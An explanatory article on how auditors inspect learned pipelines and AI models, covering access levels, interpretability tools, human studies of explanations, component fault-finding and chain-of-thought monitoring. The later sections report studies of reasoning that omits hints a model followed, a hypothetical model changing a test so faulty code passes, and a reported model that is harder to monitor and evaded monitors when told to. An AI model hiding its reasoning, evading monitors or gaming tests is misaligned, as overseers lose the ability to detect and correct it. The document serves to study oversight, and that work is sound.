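# Inspecting learned pipelines: what their statistics and reasoning show to human auditors

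## What a learned pipeline is and what can be shown of it

A learned pipeline is a computer system in which several trained components process an input in turn, each passing its output to the next. A trained component's behaviour depends on numbers fitted to examples rather than on rules written by a programmer. Social media feeds, self-driving cars and chatbots with safety filters all work this way. Because much of such a system's behaviour depends on the fitted numbers, its source code explains only part of what it does. Auditors, regulators and users who want to know why a system treated a case as it did therefore depend on what its owner can show them of its inner workings. It is an open question whether they can judge reliably from this evidence.

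Meta's public description *Instagram Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, is detailed enough to follow one post through a pipeline. Suppose that a user's friend posts a photograph of a bicycle. The system gathers all the posts from accounts the user follows and removes those that break Instagram's rules. A lightweight model then selects about 700 of the most relevant. Further models predict how long the user would look at the photograph and how likely she is to skip it or send it to someone. These predictions are intermediate outputs, which later components use as inputs. The system then calculates a relevance score for about 500 posts, puts them in order and displays them. If the photograph never appears, the user cannot tell from her screen whether the rules filter removed it, the lightweight model did not select it or its final score placed it too low.

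Meta does not publish how the predictions combine into a score. X, formerly Twitter, has released much of its feed's code, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found that the base score there is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of response, such as a like or a reply, and each w is the weight that the platform gives to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bicycle post has a 10% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, while a rival post has 30% and 1%. If both weights are 1, the rival ranks first, with a score of 0.31 to the bicycle post's 0.15. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, the bicycle post ranks first, with 0.60 to 0.40. A reader who has all the predictions but not the weights therefore can't tell which post ranks first.

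### Pipelines, single models and models with classifiers around them

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, describe a pipeline as a graph. Each node is a model, and an arrow from model v to model w means that w takes v's output as an input. For an original input x, the output of w is

f_w(x) = w(x_w, f_v(x)),

where x_w is whatever part of the input reaches w directly. Engineers call v the upstream model and w the downstream one. Anyone who tests w should notice that its inputs change whenever v changes, even if the test data stay the same.

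The broader term "compound AI system" has become common since 2024. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a system that tackles a task with several interacting components, which may include search engines and other tools that nobody trained. In the paper's hypothetical example, a language model solves 30% of coding-contest problems. Tripling its training budget would raise that to 35%, whereas a system that samples many answers from the same model and tests each one might reach 80%. Developers also add components to bring in current information or to filter what the model writes. These systems are harder to monitor and debug because the number and order of steps can differ from one input to the next.

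A monolithic model, by contrast, is one trained network that goes from input to output without separately trained parts. Its layers pass numbers to one another, but nobody trained any of them to produce "the chance that she shares this post". Its internal steps therefore have no names, and somebody has to find out what they stand for, if they stand for anything a person would recognise.

Many chatbots lie in between. One classifier screens the user's request, a large language model writes a reply, and another classifier screens the reply, but most of the work still happens inside a single large network. These auxiliary classifiers are small trained models that each read one property from a larger system, and they are monitors when they run during use to flag cases for attention. How many parts an observer counts also depends on whether they see the system from outside or inside. *AI Safety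 Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a content-moderation service that looks like one component from outside but contains a model, a set of filters, review queues and layers of customisation.

### Statistics and reasoning

The owner of a system can show an inspector its statistics and its reasoning. Statistics are the numbers: weights, scores, confidence (a score read as the chance of being right), error rates over a set of test cases, and activations. Reasoning is the content of the steps: intermediate outputs, such as a list of words or a label, and the text that a language model writes before its answer. The two overlap, since a predicted probability of a reply is both a score and an intermediate output. "Weights" can mean either the few multipliers in a feed's scoring formula, which anyone can read, or the billions of fitted numbers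 in a large network, which are unreadable to people.

Activations are the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes an input. The weights stay fixed from one input to the next; the activations change with each. A single activation seldom has a plain meaning, so researchers translate. They may train a probe, an auxiliary classifier that takes activations as its input and reads off one property. Or they may train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned stock:

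h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, with most of the a's at zero.

Each direction d is an SAE feature, and its strength a is how active the feature is on this input. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The label is an interpretation, so it can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right.

A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, feeds into that answer, but the network can also draw on the question and its own activations, and the text may omit what determined the answer. An intermediate output in a pipeline seems safer to rely on, because the next component does receive it, but that component may have other inputs too. In a car-detection system that Wu and colleagues studied, the detector takes both an upstream model's depth estimates and the original camera images, so a person who reads only the depth estimates sees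 only part of the detector's input.

### Degrees of access

How much of a learned pipeline an inspector can see depends on her access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define the usual terms in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access lets an auditor choose inputs, run the system on them and study the outputs. White-box access gives her the full system, including weights and activations, and lets her train the model further. Grey-box access gives her only some of the internal information. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

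"Grey-box" has a second meaning that matters for pipelines. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies the term to an investigator who has a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records but not its model's weights. This investigator may know every handover between components but nothing about the activations, while an auditor with grey-box access in the older sense may know about the activations but none of the handovers.

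*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit because its results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues object that black-box access prevents an auditor from studying components separately. For example, when a chatbot declines a request, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the model or a filter was responsible, and each would need a different repair. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, outsiders still had highly limited access to the internals of the most advanced systems.

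More access helps with some questions more than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks as auditors with increasing levels of access to a classifier. The first level was the output alone, the next added the raw score behind it, and later levels added the hidden layers of activations one by one, starting from the output end. Higher levels barely helped auditors estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differ between two groups, since the outputs already contain the answer. When the task was to catch a developer who reports the model's response to a different input, an auditor with only yes-or-no outputs did no better than guessing, however many queries it had, and each of the layers except the middle one improved its chances. The classifiers in both experiments were tiny and their data synthetic, so the figures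 will not carry over to large systems, but the reason for the difference between the two tasks plausibly does.

### Three tests of reliable inspection

Inspection is reliable when it passes three tests, and a display can pass one of them while failing the others.

Anything shown to an auditor must be faithful, meaning that it must match what actually determined the output. Casper and colleagues cite a requirement in a report from NIST, the American standards institute, that an accurate explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output". The direct way to check faithfulness is to alter what is shown and see whether the output changes as it should.

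It must also cover what decides the outcome. Meta lists some of the significant predictions behind the Instagram feed and the signals that inform them. Even if the list is accurate, a reader cannot work out why the bicycle post ranked below the rival post, because the list omits the weights.

Finally, a person must be able to use it to find faults without many misses or false alarms. A full printout of a large network's weights would be perfectly faithful and leave out nothing of the network, but it would be useless to a reader.

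Auditors can count a detector's misses and false alarms. The usual summary of its performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, a lie detector might score a chatbot's two lies 0.9 and 0.4 and its three honest replies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest reply, all but 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.0.

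AUROC measures how well a detector ranks replies, not how accurate its flags are at a particular threshold. If the operator flags everything above 0.5, this detector catches one lie, misses the other and wrongly flags one honest reply. When faults are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Among 100,000 replies with 100 lies, a detector that catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags 1% of the honest replies produces 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. A high AUROC on one kind of fault also does not guarantee a high AUROC on another. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on language models instructed to deceive. With full access and the most data, the detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on that kind of lie and 0.67 on kinds absent from their training.

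### Faults between the parts

Inspecting components one at a time and adding up the results often works in ordinary software, because each module has a specification and the rest of the program relies only on that. Trained components have no such specification, so inspecting them separately can miss how they depend on each other. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) points out that a downstream model may even learn to compensate for common mistakes in its inputs, in which case fixing the upstream component can do harm.

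Wu and colleagues measured such a case in a system that estimates the distance of objects from a pair of camera images and passes the estimates to models that detect cars and pedestrians. They replaced the distance model with one that had a lower average error on its own test (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detectors to work with it. The average precision of one car detector (higher is better) fell from 39.91 to 38.75. The new distance model was better at close range but worse far away, where most cars are, so its average error did not measure what the car detector needed.

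The drop for cars is small and comes from one system on one set of road scenes. The evidence from pedestrians is stronger. Precision for the same type of detector fell from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the distance estimates had improved. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisy examples of distant pedestrians were harming the detector's training. When they trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new distance model raised precision from 30.53 to 34.20. So the harm came from how the detector learned from its inputs, and they could not have found it by testing the distance model alone.

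Such faults also appear in running systems. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a question-answering system in which a language model writes answers from retrieved documents. A rebuild of the document index changed how the system measured similarity, and 40% of the retrieved documents were irrelevant. The retriever still returned documents, the language model still wrote fluent prose, and every health check passed. Answer quality fell from 0.82 to 0.59 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, and nobody noticed for eleven days. Across the paper's 150 incidents, silent failures took 4.2 days on average to detect, against 12 minutes for crashes. These figures deserve some caution because about a third of the incidents are anonymised company reports that outsiders cannot check. Paul and Nandy also attribute one failure to a threshold that changed from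 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001, which looks wrong because standard double-precision arithmetic stores both as the same number.

Neumann and Singh extend this point to safety evaluation in general. They call the cumulative interaction of components a cascade, and they observe that most audits of language-model systems largely miss it because they examine either a single component, such as the model, or the finished application as a black box. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot that he is feeling overwhelmed. A database supplies his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside classifier predicts a crisis, the prediction triggers an intervention plan, and the language model writes a reply to suit the plan. The process ends in a formal report, though the employee was only having a moment of stress. The classifier's prediction was not absurd given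 the messages it received, and each later component did roughly what its makers intended.

Testing the whole application would sometimes catch this, as Neumann and Singh acknowledge, but such a test may show that something went wrong without showing how the components produced it or which of the several companies involved should repair it. It can also miss combinations that arise only under particular conditions, and an AI agent that chooses its own tools creates new combinations as it runs. Their paper makes an argument and reports no experiment, so it does not establish how common harmful cascades are. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), no EU instrument requires a classification of the risks that emerge when individually compliant components work together.

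If faults arise at the handovers between components, an inspector most needs to see those handovers, though determining which component caused a fault is a further problem. Paul and Nandy deliberately introduced faults into a six-component test system and tried automatic checks at its handovers. One check measured whether the retrieved documents were similar enough to the question before the language model received them, and another compared the finished answer with the documents. Together the checks caught 73% of the silent failures, and the rest reached the user.

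## What readers learn from displayed weights and written reasoning

When automatic checks miss a fault, a person has to find it by reading what the system's owner can display. Researchers measure how well people do this by testing whether they can predict what the model will do on a new case and whether they notice when it is wrong. The best-known experiments on the question found that people can do well on one test and poorly on the other, even though someone who can follow a calculation might be expected to see where it goes wrong.

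### Apartment prices with the weights shown or hidden

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four randomised experiments on a total of 3,800 people recruited online. The work predates today's chatbots.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood using a linear regression, which is about the simplest kind of trained model. It predicts a price by adding a constant to a weighted sum of the apartment's features. Some participants had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Others had a model with those two and six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. About half of each group saw the weights, and the rest saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and all eight features of each one,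 and the two models gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment in the test. Any difference in performance therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 participants practised on ten apartments and learned the true price after each. They then worked through twelve new ones. For each of these a participant guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction, and gave her own estimate of the price. A fifth group worked without any model. If m is the model's prediction, g her guess at it and e her own estimate of the price, then

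simulation error = |m − g|, and deviation = |m − e|.

A small simulation error suggests that a reader understands how the model works. A small deviation from the model's prediction is desirable when the model is right and undesirable when it is badly wrong.

People who saw two weights predicted the model's output most accurately. The weights were $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, which most people can apply roughly in their heads. People who saw eight weights predicted the model's output less accurately than the groups that saw none. Being able to predict the two-feature model did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, they would have made smaller errors by copying the model, but they deviated from it about as much as people given the eight-feature model with hidden weights deviated from theirs.

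To test whether people notice large errors, the researchers ended the series with two odd apartments. Both models add $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the predicted price of a one-bedroom apartment is $700,000 higher with three bathrooms than with one. Participants who could see this weight corrected the inflated prediction less than participants who saw no weights. The other apartment was a milder case, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The size of the corrections there did not differ significantly, but people who saw the weights again made worse estimates of the price, and people with no model did better on average than people who had one. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median, gave similar results.

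Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the disadvantage of visible weights. A reader busy with the weights may overlook unusual details of the apartment. Or writing down an accurate guess of the model's inflated prediction may pull her own estimate upwards. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants priced every apartment before they heard of any model, and the disadvantage disappeared. The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, left out the step of guessing the model's prediction, and the disadvantage came back even though no such guess could influence the estimate. It disappeared again when a message in red pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This suggests that the disadvantage came mostly from overlooked details.

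The participants were members of the public who spent a short time on one small model, and professional auditors might do better. The paper also doesn't make a case for hiding weights. The researchers designed the odd apartments by noticing the large weight on bathrooms and working out which inputs would make the model go wrong, which they note would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the weights therefore helped the researchers find inputs on which the model would fail, but hindered participants who were judging one apartment after another. An auditor's work is more like the researchers' search, while a moderator or loan officer who reviews individual decisions is in the participants' position.

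### Newer studies of explanations

A later user study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), found weak evidence that showing people how a model works improves their predictions. Participants predicted demand for rental bikes with the help of either a black box or a "white-box" model, which plots how each predictor relates to demand. The white-box group made smaller errors on average, but the p-value was 0.090, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur in about 9% of such experiments if the display had no effect. This finding does not contradict the apartment results, in which visible weights did harm on a few odd cases, because an average over many cases reveals little about such exceptions.

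Another problem with average error is that a reader can lower it by copying good predictions without knowing where the model is weak. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) therefore measures prediction, understanding of the model and error identification separately, again with bike rentals. The researchers trained the model on a thinned-out part of the data, and participants have to identify the ranges where its predictions differ most from those of a model trained on all the data. This is closer to an auditor's task than pricing a single case.

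Readers might also fail because the explanations they get are inaccurate. To rule this out, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, controlled how accurate the explanations were. They showed 200 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, a series of jagged line charts and asked which of two classes an AI would assign to each. The AI was simulated, and its decision depended only on whether the researchers had hidden a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at a random place in the line. Coloured shading, of the kind that real explanation methods produce, marked the part of the line that supposedly determined the decision.

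The line also had many chance peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the shading to know where to look. The shading marked the location but didn't reveal the class, so they still had to examine the line there. In one group the shading matched the true region exactly. In the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways until it overlapped the true region by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants had 20 practice charts with feedback and then 20 test charts without it. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

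| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Mean share of decisions predicted | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

The accuracy of the shading matters, at least when it falls as low as 70%, though the study could not determine whether 85% is worse than 100%. Even with perfectly accurate shading, the average score was only 69%, because one cluster of people predicted the decisions well and another stayed near chance. Less accurate shading mainly shrank the successful cluster, and with 70% overlap or less nobody scored above 75%.

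Only 14 of the 51 people who saw perfect shading could say afterwards that peaks and valleys distinguished the classes. Another 31 named something else, such as the overall trend, though some people who gave a wrong account had still predicted the decisions accurately. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their actual performance only in the group with perfect shading, so readers given a poor explanation could not rely on their own sense of having understood it.

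The charts had unlabeled axes and the median participant finished in about twelve minutes, so the study provides little evidence about what training could achieve. An intermediate output in ordinary words, such as a list that crowd workers can correct, may also be easier to use. Still, Baer and colleagues gave participants an explanation that was faithful by construction and covered everything that decided the outcome, and many participants could not use it.

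### Experts and the labels on internal features

One recent study gave specialists, who might be expected to do better, a harder kind of display, the labels on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. An SAE splits activations into tens or hundreds of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers have one language model write a label for each feature from passages that activate it. They often use another model to score the label. In one scoring test, this second model receives the label and a mixture of passages and has to pick out those that activate the feature.

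This procedure is itself a learned pipeline, in which the autoencoder extracts the features, an explainer labels them and a scorer rates the labels. A low score can come from a bad label or from a feature with no pattern to describe. A high score can also be wrong, since language models do most of the labelling and scoring. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that adds human judgement back to the process. They applied it to 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, with labels from three language models for each feature.

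Three researchers with one to three years of interpretability experience each spent about two hours with the tool. They had to decide whether a feature was well explained and, if not, which component was at fault. They blamed the explainer when the passages had something in common that was missing from the labels, such as a prefix or a topic. They blamed the autoencoder when a feature activated on passages with nothing in common, which Kim and Lee's team calls "noisy activation", or when two features split one concept arbitrarily. Each researcher made between 138 and 168 judgements by hand, and a small classifier extended them to the remaining features.

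The experts found noisy features that had passed automatic scoring. On a reference set of 233 features, a procedure that relied on the scores alone found 10% of the noisy ones and certified 58% of them as well explained. The experts, using their classifiers, found between 67% and 87%. All three mostly blamed the autoencoder. Among the features they judged by hand, they attributed 16, 20 and 25 to noisy activation, and 5, 9 and 6 to labels that had missed a pattern. Someone who saw only low scores might spend weeks improving the explainer's instructions when the remedy is to retrain the autoencoder.

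One expert also found a fault by comparing two features. Feature 13143 was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label was accurate, and the arbitrary boundary between them could be seen only by reading the two together.

Over all five categories, however, the experts barely beat the automatic scores. Kim and colleagues report a macro-F1, which weights all categories equally, of 0.36 for the score-only procedure and 0.37 to 0.41 for individual experts. The experts' lead was small because they missed many of the split concepts and rejected more of the sound labels. Their low scores came mostly from the automatic extension. The judgements they made by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, while those the classifiers added scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Pooling all three experts gave 0.62.

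Even these figures measure agreement rather than truth, because nobody knows independently what a feature represents. One of the paper's own researchers drew up the reference answers with the help of a language model, from the same evidence that the experts had seen. Three participants are too few to conclude much about experts in general, but one result fits the apartment experiments well. The expert who read the machine-written descriptions before the passages later reversed three of their own judgements, while the two who formed a view from the passages first did not have this problem.

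### Why written reasoning can inform and mislead

A chain of thought seems to avoid these difficulties because it is already in words. There is also good reason to expect it to be informative. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each small piece of text it writes. If a problem needs more successive steps than that limit allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them as input for what follows. The text is then part of the computation, like an intermediate output in a pipeline.

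On an easy question, the network may reach its answer without using its written reasoning, and the steps can be plausible yet have no influence on the answer. Even on a hard question, the written reasoning is only one route from the prompt to the answer, so something in the prompt can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

Researchers distinguish faithfulness from monitorability. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a chain of thought can give a monitor useful evidence even if it does not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. For example, if a model writes that it will change a test so that its faulty program passes, that sentence is enough reason to raise an alarm, even though it may poorly describe what happened in the network.

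No text could report every detail of a network's computation, so *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reasonably requires only that a monitor can tell that something was among the key factors behind the answer. The paper shows that monitoring can fail even when the model could not have reached its answer without the written steps. Those steps can be necessary for the arithmetic without containing the reason an auditor is looking for. For example, a model might need to write out a long calculation of an applicant's credit score and still leave out that the applicant's name had affected one of the starting figures.

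### Tests with planted hints

Researchers usually test for omissions in written reasoning by planting a hint in the question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B, and comparing the model's answers with and without it. If the model switches to B only when the hint is there, the hint affected the answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran this test on reasoning models and found that the written reasoning often omitted a hint that the model had followed.

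*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested whether models disclose hints more often when told to be open about them. In one of its experiments, with 660 answers across three conditions, the models mentioned the hint in 51.4% of answers without special instructions and in 86.4% when asked for transparency. But the request also made them follow the hint more often (53.2% of answers instead of 29.5%), and the share of correct answers fell from 43.6% to 27.7%. An auditor who used such an instruction to get more candid reasoning would be examining behavior that differs from the model's behavior in normal use.

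The same figures show that a mention is weak evidence of influence. In at least a third of the answers given with the instruction, the model mentioned a hint but did not follow it. Someone who reads "the note suggests B" in a chain of thought therefore knows that the model processed the note, but not that the note influenced the answer. The mention rate also varied. With the instruction, it was 100% in the paper's main experiment and between 85% and 90% for a wider set of hint types.

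Planted hints are also a narrow test, with one known cue and one predictable effect. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method for more faithful reasoning that produced a gain of 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on a more general set of benchmark questions.

### OpenAI's measurements and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's researchers developed a broader set of tests for monitorability, which has three parts according to *Learning to Be Monitored*. In intervention tests, which extend the method of planted hints, the researchers change the input or the surroundings and check whether a monitor can find evidence that the change influenced the model. In process tests, they take correct answers and check whether the monitor can identify a valid path to the solution. In outcome-property tests, they check whether the monitor detects behaviour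 that they have labelled independently, such as cheating on programming tasks that have no honest solution. They also compare monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything, to measure how much the reasoning adds.

Scoring an intervention test takes some care, because a model may succeed with a hint when it would have succeeded anyway, and then there is nothing to report. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that allows for this. Let p₁ be the success rate with the hint and p₀ the rate without it. The smallest share of the successes with the hint that the hint itself can account for is

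R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁,

and the score is the share of these successes that the monitor attributes to the hint, divided by R, with a maximum of 1. If a model succeeds 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without, R is 0.75. A monitor that attributes 60% of the successes to the hint then scores 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. The formula works with shares because nobody can tell, for a single successful run, whether it would have succeeded without the hint. It has an obvious gap: a monitor that blames the hint every time gets full marks. So a reader of such scores also needs to know the rate of false alarms.

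In September 2026 OpenAI published monitorability results for its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, as reporting "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Even when monitors had the full context, Astra was significantly less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. According to the card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the decrease means that the chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour. OpenAI tested the model under ordinary conditions and under adversarial ones, in which it tried to induce the model to evade the monitors.

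OpenAI had seen no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary text, which suggested that the risk of evasion might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This agrees with the argument that written steps are most informative when the model needs them. OpenAI also noted that most of the evidence that Astra could evade monitors came from tests in which researchers had told it to. Across its alignment evaluations as a whole, OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

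A model that misbehaves less and is harder to read may well be safer to use, but the evidence for its good behaviour is also weaker to the extent that the evaluations rely on its chain of thought. OpenAI made all these measurements itself.

Part of the public concern was about Astra's use of looped transformers, networks that run the same layers several times (Fortune, 2026). These networks can do more computation on activations before they write anything, so they may have less need to write intermediate steps. The experts who spoke to Fortune feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until the reasoning steps became completely opaque, though they did not claim that it necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki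 to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. According to Gizmodo, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers had already put their names to a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight.

### Explanations scored by prediction

Hint tests and monitorability scores examine the text of an explanation. Another approach, like the apartment experiments, tests whether an explanation helps anyone predict the model. Karvonen and colleagues built a large test of this kind in August 2026, with AI agents instead of people as the readers.

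They began by collecting odd behaviour from real conversations. In one case a user asked Gemma-3-27B, another open model from Google, to explain a program containing a function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second. For the arguments 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. An investigating agent then edited the prompt in various ways and ran the model again. When it renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake occurred only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused most of the mistakes.

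Each such experiment gives readers a claim to judge, namely that a certain edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To guard against chance results, the researchers counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false only if it was at most 15. They also discarded claims with vague causes, edits that altered several things at once and results that did not recur on a second run. This left 1,294 claims for Gemma.

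The reader was a strong language model, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main runs. It saw the conversation and the claim and gave a probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. These were a sparse autoencoder with labelled features; an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations; and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in prose. If these tools explain the behaviour, the reader's AUROC should rise.

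| What the reader could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the readers, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The outcome was the same with more tool calls, other settings, a second target model, and a target that writes out its reasoning. With that last target, the researchers also found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even when the chain of thought was visible.

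With the tools, the readers changed their answers in roughly a tenth of cases, sometimes for the better. In one of the failures, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. Xqc is also a famous streamer, and the natural-language autoencoder produced descriptions of famous streamers. The reader wrongly concluded that the default setting was irrelevant, which it had been less inclined to do from the conversation alone.

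The tools usually described both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour that followed, but hardly ever the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in three of the 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour. Less direct clues were common, but they mostly repeated what the reader could already see in the conversation. Overall, the descriptions made the reader more likely to answer "no effect". The reader's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

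By contrast, the same kinds of tool do help in tests such as AuditBench, in which researchers implant a hidden behaviour by further training. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an implanted behaviour leaves concepts in the activations that stand out because they don't belong in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually visible in the prompt, but it is hard to tell which of many ordinary details was responsible.

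The test covers only causes that an edit to the prompt can expose. An auditor with access to the model doesn't need an explanation to find these, since she can make the edit and count the results. The tools would be most valuable where no such edit is available, for instance if she wants to know whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without mentioning it. The tools' failure on the easier questions is a bad sign for the harder ones, but only indirect evidence. The readers also weren't allowed to change the prompt or the activations, so the result doesn't extend to methods that intervene in the network.

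A model might still explain itself better than a tool can. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on tens of thousands of claims about their own behaviour, and both became much better at predicting which edits would change it. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the conversation alone. But in a further experiment, two small models each learned to predict the other as well as itself from the same data, so there was no sign that either had used private knowledge of its own workings. The researchers also trained models to write free-form explanations of what they had done. Reading these helped weaker language models predict the behaviour of the model that wrote them, but it made stronger models' predictions worse, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

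## Finding the faulty component in a captioning system and in agent teams

An auditor can edit what one component of a pipeline passes to the next, as well as the prompt. If she corrects a component's output by hand and reruns the later components, any improvement in the final result measures how much that component's mistakes had worsened it. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) used this method in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* to study a photo-captioning system, with crowd workers making the corrections.

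### Correcting one component at a time

The captioning system, which other researchers built in 2015, has three trained components. A word detector lists words for what it finds in the photograph, using a vocabulary of 1,000 common words, and gives each a score. A language model, much smaller and simpler than those behind today's chatbots, receives the list but not the photograph and writes 500 likely captions. A reranker compares the captions with the photograph and picks the one that seems to fit best.

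Nushi and colleagues used 1,000 photographs and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers first rated the system's own captions from 1 to 5, and a caption counted as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it a 4 or 5. Workers then corrected the output of one component. The researchers put the corrected output back into the pipeline, ran the later components unchanged, and had workers rate the new captions.

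Each correction task simulated an improved version of one component, so workers saw only that component's input. For the detector, they looked at the photograph and its word list and added or removed objects and activities. For the language model, they read captions without the photograph and marked those that were clumsy or described something implausible, such as a cat playing a video game, and the researchers deleted the marked captions. For the reranker, workers saw the photograph with its ten best captions in random order and chose up to three, and the caption chosen most often became the new one. When the researchers repaired all three components, they worked in pipeline order, so each later correction started from the improved output of the component before it.

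| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Cost of the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Word detector | 68.0% | $450 |
| Language model | 59.3% | $900 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | $250 |
| All three | 86.9% | $1,600 |

The ratings cost another $250, bringing the total for the experiment to $1,850. Repairing the reranker raised the share of satisfactory captions by 15.8 percentage points, and repairing the detector raised it by 10.2, although the system's designers had expected improvements to the detector to matter more. Repairing the language model was the most expensive fix and gained only 1.5 points, because most captions with bad language had other faults as well.

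The comparison somewhat favours the reranker because workers who choose the best of ten captions are doing almost the same thing as the workers who later rate the winner, whereas a corrected word list still has to pass through two imperfect components. The corrections also simulate a nearly perfect component, which engineers may be unable to build. Nushi and colleagues suggest feeding in only some of the corrections to simulate a more realistic improvement. Their percentages therefore measure the potential gain from improving each component, and a designer still has to estimate how much work it would take to achieve that gain. Retraining the later components could also change the results. Wu and colleagues retrained their car detectors after replacing the distance model, while Nushi and colleagues left the later components as they were.

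The method requires a modular system whose components have clearly defined inputs and outputs that people can understand, such as lists of words rather than lists of activations. With a monolithic captioning model, a worker would have nothing to correct between the photograph and the caption, although engineers can sometimes design a readable step into a system from the start. The method also assumes that components run in a fixed direction without loops.

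### Entangled faults

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* gives a tax program as an example of ordinary software. One part computes income, one computes deductions and one prints the return. Each part's output is either right or wrong for the input it received, which makes a fault easy to locate. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault is in the part that computed income.

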